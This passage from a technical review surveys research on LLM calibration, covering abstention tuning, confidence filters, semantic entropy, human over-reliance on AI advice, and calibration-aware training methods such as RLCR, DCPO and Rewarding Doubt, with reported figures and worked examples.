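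The training made the model more likely to decline when its answer would have been wrong. On DBpedia, it removed 80% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones, so the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 67% to 86%. A milder version kept the training but dropped the instruction during testing. On SimpleQA, this reduced wrong answers to 26.8% and right ones only to 17.3%. Developers can therefore choose after training how cautious the model should be.

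The results depended heavily on the training target for unknown facts. In another version, Huang, Xu and colleagues trained the model on the true answer even for questions it had answered wrongly. This model withheld only 13.7% of its answers on SimpleQA and got 68.4% wrong, nearly twice as many as before training. It had apparently learned to produce an answer whether or not it could answer correctly. The earlier finding that tuning on unknown facts gave better calibration than tuning on known ones doesn't contradict this, because that experiment used multiple-choice questions with no option to decline.

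Training a model to answer "I am unsure" may teach it to deny knowing something that it knows. The targets are based on what the model knew before training, and Yona and colleagues warn that fixed examples go out of date as the model changes. ConfQA also judged what the model knew from one answer per question, so a lucky guess counted as knowledge.

Withholding an answer reduces accuracy much less when the system can look the answer up. Huang, Xu and colleagues connected the tuned model to a search system and used the search result whenever the model was unsure. On SimpleQA, the combination was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% when the system searched for every question. On CRAG, it was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.1% when the system always searched, and the median response time was 1.3 seconds instead of 1.9.

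## Whether confident errors do more harm

A confident error is more likely to do damage than a doubtful one, because doubt gives software a reason to look the fact up and gives a person a reason to check it. If this is right, tuning that raises both accuracy and confidence could still leave users worse off. The evidence is strong where software decides which answers to use, but much weaker where people decide.

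### How harm can rise with accuracy

The expected harm from an answer depends on how often the model is wrong, how often someone acts on a wrong answer and how much that costs:

$$\text{harm} = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{error}) \times \text{loss}$$

Suppose tuning cuts a model's errors from 50% of its answers to 40%, but raises the chance that a user acts on an error from 50% to 80%. If each error acted on causes 1 unit of harm, the average harm per answer rises from 0.25 to 0.32 units. Harm would fall only if the chance of a user acting on an error stayed below 62.5%.

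This calculation leaves out the value of right answers. If users act on right answers as often as on wrong ones, the share of answers that are both right and acted on rises from 0.25 to 0.48. Users then act on 23 more right answers per hundred and 7 more wrong ones. The tuned model is worse overall only if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. That is unlikely in a pub quiz but quite possible when the question is about a drug dose.

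### What a confidence filter lets through

Many systems use a model's answer automatically if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise send the question to a person or a search engine. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues report counts that show how tuning affects such a filter with a token-confidence threshold of 0.95. The main results for Mistral-7B conflict with the breakdown by question set, so the table gives both.

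| Mistral-7B with a filter at 0.95 | Main results: base → tuned | Breakdown: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 10,622 → 12,971 | 14,305 → 11,662 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 97 → 1,366 | 63 → 1,630 |
| Chance that a wrong answer passes | 0.9% → 10.5% | 0.4% → 14.0% |
| Right answers that pass | 2,378 → 4,133 | 5,872 → 8,973 |
| Share wrong among answers that pass | 3.9% → 24.8% | 1.1% → 15.4% |

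In the breakdown, tuning raised accuracy from 36% to 48% but also did more harm, because 26 times as many wrong answers passed the filter. In the main results, accuracy fell, but the total number of errors grew by only 22%, so almost all of the increase in errors that passed the filter still came from higher confidence.

In the main results, the filter accepts 1,269 more wrong answers after tuning, but also 1,755 more right ones. An operator who gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for an error would prefer the tuned model, which scores 2,767 against the base model's 2,281. But that operator would have little reason to set the threshold at 0.95, which corresponds to a penalty of 19 points under the rule that links thresholds to penalties. At that penalty, the base model scores 535 and the tuned model about −21,800.

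The errors that pass are also hard for people to catch later. In the breakdown, the tuned Mistral-7B made confident errors on 9.4% of PopQA questions and 4.6% of TriviaQA questions. Huang and colleagues found that, within PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Far fewer people would notice a wrong birthplace for a minor politician than the mistaken claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, which most would catch. The wrong birthplace may also do less harm, though.

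### Would a stricter threshold help?

An operator who discovers the problem could raise the threshold. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking the answers above 0.95 and discarding those with the lowest token confidence.

| Share of confident answers kept | Mistral-7B, share right | Qwen3-8B, share right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| 70% | 79.1% | 82.0% |

Even after discarding 30% of answers, the filter would pass wrong answers about 20% of the time, compared with 4% or less for the base models at the original threshold, because the tuned models' confidence in right and wrong answers overlaps too much. Among answers with confidence above 0.95, token confidence separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B.

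Recalibration wouldn't fix this, because it changes the confidence values without changing their order. It would correctly lower confidence values of 0.95 or above to about 0.75. A filter that required 0.95 would then reject nearly everything, which would prevent the errors but also lose about 4,000 right answers that the tuned model gave with high confidence. An operator with a sample of checked answers can therefore avoid being misled by the tuned model's confidence, but can't filter its answers as well as the base model's.

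### Checking whether repeated samples agree

A filter could ignore token probabilities and ask the model the same question several times. Tuning weakens this check as well, since 68.4% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's recurred at a temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced recurrence in Mistral-7B to 44.1%, but the extra variety came mostly from other wrong answers, and only 12.4% of samples gave the right one.

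Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, where the check does about as well as random guessing.

That result can't hold for tuned models in general. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models, most of them instruction-tuned, with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B.

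The difference is probably due largely to which answers were tested. In a separate test limited to answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95, Huang and colleagues found that agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The semantic entropy result of 0.51 is so close to these figures that it probably also describes answers that were already confident. This restriction removes most of the cases where samples would disagree, so even a good detector would do badly. If the base models' 0.78 covers all their answers, the comparison exaggerates the effect of tuning.

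A filter with a good AUROC can still let through too many errors. Phillips and colleagues set a target error rate for each filter, chose the loosest threshold that met it on one set of questions, then measured the error rate on new questions. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, filters based on entropy could not get the error rate below 15% without declining most questions. When the target was strict, the actual error rate was well above it.

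The cause is a group of errors with almost no entropy. Suppose a model answers 400 questions with a semantic entropy of zero and gets 60 of them wrong. Zero is the strictest threshold, so a filter based on semantic entropy alone can't get the error rate among the answers it keeps below 15%. This doesn't show up in AUROC, which compares all right answers with all wrong ones, including the many high-entropy errors that are easy to catch. Phillips and colleagues found a large cluster of answers with almost no entropy, both right and wrong, in Qwen3 4B.

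Adding a correctness probe improved the results. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. On its own, it had an AUROC of 0.888 for Qwen3 4B, slightly above semantic entropy, but it was clearly worse than semantic entropy for Llama and Ministral. The two signals were only moderately correlated, so combining them usually beat using either alone and brought most filters closer to their target error rates. On MedicalQA, the hardest of the three question sets, the probe was difficult to calibrate, and adding it to semantic entropy didn't reliably bring the error rate to its target.

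The probe has to learn from answers that someone has already checked, so an operator needs labelled data to get the improvement. Phillips and colleagues also tested only finished models. Their results show that filters miss low-entropy errors, but not how many of those errors tuning created.

### People given wrong answers

People can notice signs of error that a filter can't, such as an implausible date, but they often don't look for them. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people follow wrong automated advice partly because they miss signs of error and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

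A widely reported experiment from July 2026, in which the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, seems to show how strong this tendency is. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures are correct, but they come from different groups of participants, and the accuracy figure means little unless readers know how the questions were chosen.

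*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is the original study. The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly. In all but the first experiment, the advice came from a fixed set of the model's earlier answers. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from an experiment with 310 people. The accuracy figures pool the participants in later experiments who had no money at stake.

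The experiments deliberately used wrong advice, because when advice is usually right, following it is sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" answers could simply mean that people had learned something. In one experiment, with 843 people, those with nothing at stake and no AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, the  figures were 2% declined, 11% right and about 87% wrong. Some people must have given up right answers, since the group with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right. In another experiment, with 812 people, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

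The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed it automatically, as search engines do with AI summaries, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment with 843 people, paid participants without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent per question. Paid participants with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question.

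The payments also made people more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of wrong answers was 76% instead of 87%. Reliance therefore depends partly on the loss, so multiplying a large loss by a reliance rate measured in a quiz with nothing at stake will overestimate the harm. The stakes in this study were tiny, so it can't show how careful people would be if a mistake could lose them a job or a benefit payment.

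Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice but didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. Their study is therefore evidence that people rely on AI answers in general, not that they rely more on confident ones. Its results also suggest a limit to the effect of confidence, since people who follow nearly every answer can't follow confident answers much more often.

### Wording that sounds sure

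Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the wording. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered open trivia questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right from the text alone, without the model's probabilities.

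In the main experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin with a statement that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. They also varied the explanation that followed, which was long, short or left out. Each question appeared in every style across participants, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

For all three models, each step up in stated certainty made people more confident in the answer. The data were more than 100 times as likely if wording mattered as if it didn't. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A model can therefore gain trust by writing more, whether or not it claims to be sure.

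Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence. They kept only the judgements where the explanation used "not sure" for low confidence, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably than with the models' default explanations.

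Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and matched wording did not raise their accuracy. They knew little about the subjects and could neither look anything up nor decline to answer. A warning that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer to choose. It would probably be more useful to a doctor who can order a test.

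Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model was right 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall. These figures imply, as a rough estimate, that participants followed about 78% of the model's wrong answers and 86% of its right ones.

With reliance already at 0.78, greater confidence can add little harm. Suppose tuning again reduces errors from 50% to 40%. Harm starts at 0.39 and would reach only 0.40 even if people followed every remaining error. The original example assumed that reliance started at 0.5, which fits users who have their own knowledge or an easy way to check. More confident wording could do real damage to those users, but for users who already accept nearly everything, the number of errors matters more than how confident the errors sound.

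### Does lower entropy change what people read?

People who use a chatbot rarely see token probabilities, so tuning that reduces a model's entropy affects them only if it changes the text they read or the answer they get when they ask again.

Steyvers and colleagues' other experiment suggests that a model's probabilities have little influence on its ordinary wording. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, measured by token probabilities. Participants then read explanations that the models wrote without any instruction about certainty. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants achieved only 0.59 to 0.60.

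The default explanations probably contained few hints of uncertainty, since readers responded strongly when a model wrote "I am not sure", though readers may have missed some hints. If a model describes a guess with 40% probability in the same words as an answer with 95% probability, raising the 40% to 95% makes no difference to someone who reads only one response.

Other models show the same disconnect. DeepSeek-V3, for example, guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday instead of declining to answer. The small instruction-tuned models nearly always state near-maximum confidence, so lowering their entropy could hardly make them sound more confident.

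Chatbots that the public uses also leave out caveats. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It analysed responses to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

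Someone who acts on an outdated rule could miss a payment or lack the right document at a polling station. But Full Fact assessed the answers themselves, and its findings don't connect the missing caveats to low entropy. A chatbot could leave out an exception for Scotland because it never learned the exception, was trained to keep answers short, or wasn't told where the user lives.

Some evidence suggests that internal certainty affects wording. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training that raised certainty made words such as "wait" and "check" rarer in mathematical reasoning. A user who reads the reasoning would see fewer signs of doubt, but it isn't clear that warnings in ordinary answers would disappear in the same way. The experiments that changed models' stated confidence by altering their internal activity also show that a causal link can exist, though it may have very little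 effect in ordinary conversation.

If judges prefer assertive answers, as Huang and colleagues suggest, preference tuning could increase both assertive wording and token confidence without either causing the other. Raising such a model's entropy would not necessarily make its wording more cautious.

Lower entropy can also affect users who ask a question more than once, even if the chatbot's tone never changes. In the two-question example, two independent attempts at question 1 originally conflict about 66% of the time, which would alert the user. After three sharpening updates, they conflict only about 13% of the time. How much this matters depends on how often people repeat a question, which neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues measured.

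A direct test would give people answers from the same model before and after tuning that raises its confidence, then record which answers they act on. To isolate the effect of wording, some participants would see versions edited to sound equally sure. Steyvers and colleagues used prompts to change the wording without changing the model, and Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong answers with no answers. Each experiment covers one part of the path from tuning to harm. Combining them requires assuming that tuning changes wording about as much as an explicit instruction does, and the default explanations give little support to that assumption.

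### What doubt costs

Hedging can also do harm by leading people to ignore right answers. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. If they had followed the model on every question, their accuracy would have risen from 51% to 52% with GPT-3.5 and from 45% to 47% with PaLM 2. For people who know less than the model, wording that encouraged them to rely on it more would have slightly improved their results.

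The film questions gave the opposite result because the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues checked three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often got the questions right, except for the hardest one. If people had followed those models' advice as readily, their accuracy could have risen. Earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that people usually give advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view. Where that still happens, people would more easily ignore a useful model if it were hesitant.

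Hedging every answer is a poor remedy for confident errors. Suppose it halves the chance that people act on any answer, right or wrong. It then halves both the harm from wrong answers and the benefit from right ones, so users are better off only if the harm was larger than the benefit. In that case, they would do even better not to use the model. Hedging is better than both unhedged answers and not using the model only when the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

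Prompting a model to sound unsure can lead it to give a false reason for doubting a correct answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly chose velocity. When the prompt told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

In a larger test, Huang and colleagues assembled 4,422 confident answers from tuned models, half right and half wrong, and tried ways to remove the errors without retraining. Instructing a model to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed 5.6% of the confident errors and kept only 65.2% of the right answers. Together, these figures are worse than declining at random, which would have removed about 35% of the errors for the same loss of right answers. However, the figures may come from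 different models, because one of the paper's tables lists both under LLaMA-3-8B while its appendix attributes the 65.2% to Qwen3-8B.

Comparing ten samples per question did less damage, keeping 97.4% of the right answers, but it removed only 6.8% of the confident errors because most of them recurred across samples. The best of the five methods, which adjusts the model's token scores using those from its earlier layers, removed 8.3%. An operator who needs to keep nearly all of a tuned model's right answers would therefore have to accept more than nine in ten of its confident errors.

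## Training for accuracy and calibration together

The best method for removing a tuned model's confident errors without retraining caught fewer than one in ten of them. Training might do better if a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. Before changing the training, though, a developer can try rescaling the finished model's confidence.

### What temperature scaling can correct

Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues described for neural networks in 2017, divides a model's scores by a single number *T* before softmax. A developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a sample of checked answers. Unlike the temperature used in sampling, this *T* changes only the reported confidence, not the answers. For a single confidence value *c*, the rescaled value *c*′ satisfies

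$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence value toward 50%.

In the two-question example, three sharpening updates left the model with 93% confidence in its wrong answer to question 1 and 97% in its right answer to question 2. On a large sample split equally between these two kinds of question, the best *T* is about 11, which lowers the confidences to 56% and 58%. Average confidence is then 7 points above the accuracy of 50%, down from 45. But the original model gave the two answers 40% and 60%, and most of that useful difference is still missing.

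Like any rescaling that keeps confidence values in order, temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, so no choice of *T* can separate right and wrong answers that training has mixed up in the ranking. (When it rescales several options at once, it can reorder close cases from different questions, but it never changes the top option.)

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and measured the model's confidence in two ways. The average token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72, so rescaling could remove much of the overconfidence and keep a useful ranking. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The model was wrong 37% of the time, and the Brier score of its stated confidence was also 0.37, which is what it would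 get by stating 100% on every answer. Rescaling could at best turn stated confidence into a constant 63%, which is calibrated but useless for finding errors.

Related methods fit more flexible curves but also keep the confidence scores in the same order, apart from ties. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied one such method, isotonic regression, to a Qwen3-1.7B model trained with RLVR to label prompts as safe or unsafe. ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.048. The AUROC before rescaling was only 0.567, so the corrected confidence was still a poor guide to which labels were wrong.

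### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state its confidence after each answer and rewards both. If *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R - (c - R)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for that answer. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

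$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 \;=\; p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*, and the expected score is then *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the ideal model gives the answer most likely to be right and states *p* as its confidence.

If answer A to a type of question is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, a model earns 0.49 on average by answering A with 70% confidence. It earns 0.40 on average by answering A with 100% confidence, and 0.09 by answering B with 30% confidence.

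The reward needs both terms. With the Brier term alone, answering A with 70% confidence would score −0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Adding the correctness term removes the incentive to give absurd answers, because the best real answer then scores *p*² while the absurd answer still scores 0.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score would bring the problem back. At the best confidence, the expected reward would be *p* minus the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome, in natural logarithms. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would do better with a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because for small enough *p* the entropy exceeds any fixed multiple of *p*.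 Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded proper scoring rules, but the log score is unbounded.

### Where confidence is read

A model that is ideal under the RLCR reward can be calibrated by one measure of confidence and overconfident by another. On the 70/30 question, it always answers A, so repeated samples agree 100% of the time and the token probability of A is close to 100%, while its stated confidence is 70%. The correctness term pushes the probability of the best answer toward 1, as in ordinary RLVR, but the stated confidence can differ from that probability.

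To be calibrated by agreement on this question, the model would have to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. Its sampled answers would then be right 58% of the time instead of 70%. Accuracy and calibration conflict in this case, although greedy decoding would avoid this loss of accuracy by always choosing A. For stated confidence, they don't conflict at the optimum. Ma and colleagues proved the gradient conflict for a model that lowers its confidence by changing which responses it gives, whereas RLCR also lets the model state a different confidence after the same response.

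Token probability is an especially poor measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. For every model and dataset, the final label had a token probability above 99% in at least 94.6% of responses. When they replaced the reasoning behind a label with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label, the final label switched in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 100%. The model mostly copies the label from the conclusion of the preceding text, so the label's probability measures how clearly that text points to a label, not whether the label is right.

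RLVR can't fix this by choosing among sampled responses, because the label has a moderate probability in almost none of them. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore train the label token separately. GRPO updates the reasoning, while a cross-entropy loss moves the label's probability towards 100% when the label is right and towards an even split over the options when it is wrong.

| Qwen3-8B | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
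|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| GRPO with separate label training | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |
| SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |

Training used only CommonsenseQA questions, so the OpenBookQA results suggest the improvement carries over to similar tests. However, Qwen3-4B's improvement came with a 2.7-point loss of accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Yaldiz and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its test results, which probably inflates all the scores.

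The training target itself leaves some overconfidence. With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the average target for the chosen label is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 85%, while a calibrated model would need an average target of 70%. The even split used when the chosen label is wrong keeps that label's probability from falling below the alternative's, so the label continues to match the reasoning.

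### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

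| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than a point of accuracy. A separate pair of runs on mathematics gave a similar result. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and RLVR 72.9%, but RLCR's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR.

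Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from closing the gap between average confidence and accuracy. RLCR cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% on every answer would have achieved about 0.24. The remaining gain came from telling right answers from wrong ones. HotpotQA may make this unusually easy, since a missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt. On the other datasets, ECE was still high, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

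Damani and colleagues also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the effect of this analysis from that of the reward, they tested each model with and without the analysis. Adding it to the RLVR model lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain, and a developer can keep much of that gain without the longer responses.

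Calibrated confidence also helped the model choose between answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote. With this weighting, one confident vote for the correct answer can outweigh two doubtful votes for the same wrong answer.

In one variant of RLCR, Damani and colleagues used SFT to train the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before training it on mathematics. This produced the lowest ECE on mathematics, 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without SFT. They suspect that the SFT made the model forget some of what it knew.

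### Does RLCR lose accuracy?

Ma and colleagues dispute that RLCR preserves accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B separately with GRPO, RLCR and their own method, DCPO, and tested each version on five sets of mathematics problems. All ECE values in the table are for stated confidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 25.8% | 0.435 |
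| GRPO, confidence stated | 57.4% | 40.0% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, confidence not stated | 60.4% | 42.5% | – |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 32.8% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 41.6% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points below that of the GRPO model that didn't have to state its confidence, and it was lower on all five tests. Compared with GRPO with stated confidence, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate overall but did better on three of the five tests. That 0.9-point gap came entirely from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each has 30 problems, so a 7-point difference on one of them is about two problems.

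Results on code support Ma and colleagues more clearly. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, RLCR scored 26.7% and 24.8%, compared with 32.0% and 27.8% for GRPO. Damani and colleagues used a different model and different tasks, so their finding of almost no loss in accuracy can also be right. The reward has the same optimum in both studies, but training may reduce accuracy as it approaches that optimum.

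GRPO's way of assigning credit suggests how rewarding calibration can reinforce wrong reasoning or discourage sound reasoning. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, seven with 90% confidence and one with 10%. Under an ordinary correctness reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. Under RLCR, the response with 10% confidence receives −0.01 and the others −0.81, so its advantage is about +2.6. Every token in a response shares that advantage, so the update makes the wrong reasoning more likely along with the appropriately low confidence. In a group with mostly right answers, a right answer with low confidence can receive a below-average reward, and the update then makes its sound reasoning less likely.

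DCPO, short for decoupled calibration policy optimisation, prevents this by giving the two parts of a response separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. Tokens before the marker receive an advantage based only on whether the answer is right. Tokens after it receive an advantage based on

$$-\,\bigl|\,c - \bigl(\lambda\,\bar{R} + (1-\lambda)\,R\bigr)\bigr|$$

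where *R̄* is the share of right answers in the group and *λ* sets the balance between that share and the result of the individual answer. The group's share is a steadier target, since a single result is always 0 or 1, even for a question the model gets right half the time.

In mathematics, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and cut ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, while GRPO cut it to 0.372. RLCR reached 0.139, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was in accuracy. In code, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.175, compared with 51.4% and 0.287 for GRPO.

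Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy in mathematics fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. This is better evidence for separate rewards than the comparison with RLCR, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But it doesn't show that a shared reward always damages calibration, since RLCR also applies one reward to the whole response and had a much lower ECE.

Ma and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the absolute difference that DCPO uses isn't one. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, and trains with *λ* = 0.5. The target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. Absolute error is lowest at the median of the targets, so the best confidence to state is 85%. With a squared difference, the best confidence would be the average of the targets, 70%.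 DCPO's low ECE shows that it can work anyway, but the published proof doesn't explain why.

### Training confidence after fixing the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) completely separates answering from stating confidence. The model first answers a question, and the answer then becomes part of the prompt. Reinforcement learning updates only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. If *c* is that number divided by 10, the reward is log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, with limits that prevent infinite penalties. The log score is safe here because the model can't raise its score by changing its answer.

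On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Unlike ConfQA, which trains a model to withhold doubtful answers, this method keeps every answer and adds a confidence score. It isn't designed to raise accuracy, so a developer who wants both has to improve the answers separately, and later training could make the confidence scores inaccurate.

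The improvement carried over only partly to multiple-choice tests that weren't part of the training. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC improved from 0.543 to 0.639. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared their method with a simple classifier on the model's internal state. The classifier was slightly better calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but did worse on both new tests.

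A long answer may mix well-known claims with guesses, so a single confidence score is not enough. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to split its answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each. They found that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration led to uniformly high confidence, so their method, CURE, trains in stages. SFT and reinforcement learning first teach the format. DPO then uses pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence, and trains the model to prefer the one whose confidence fits the facts better. A last round of reinforcement learning rewards true claims but doesn't train on the confidence tokens.

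In that last round, each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The test penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose work the same way. In use, the trained model also leaves out claims when its confidence in them falls below a chosen threshold.

Liu and Wang raised accuracy in biographies from 45.7% of claims to 65.9%. About three quarters of the gain came with the DPO stage, which raised accuracy from 49.2% to 64.7%, probably because better confidence estimates made the threshold more effective. But calibration in biographies worsened, with ECE rising from 0.124 before training to 0.189 after, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. On FactBench, a broader set of prompts, accuracy also rose, while ECE improved from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667.

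### Changing entropy and margins directly

Some methods adjust the model's token probabilities instead of training a stated number. Label smoothing does this for every training example, or for those the model already knows. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, change entropy in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions. At each position in an example answer, they compare the model's most likely token with the actual one. If *P* is the probability of the most likely token and *H* is the token entropy, the loss is

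$$-P\log(\tanh H)\ \text{ if the token is wrong},\qquad -(1-P)\log(1-\tanh H)\ \text{ if it is right}$$

The tanh function maps entropy to a value between 0 and 1. Lowering the loss raises entropy where the model is wrong and lowers it where the model is right, whereas entropy minimisation lowers it in both cases.

The loss has two limitations. When the model is wrong, the loss spreads out the probability without directly raising the probability of the actual token. It also treats any token that differs from the example as an error, even one that begins an equally good wording.

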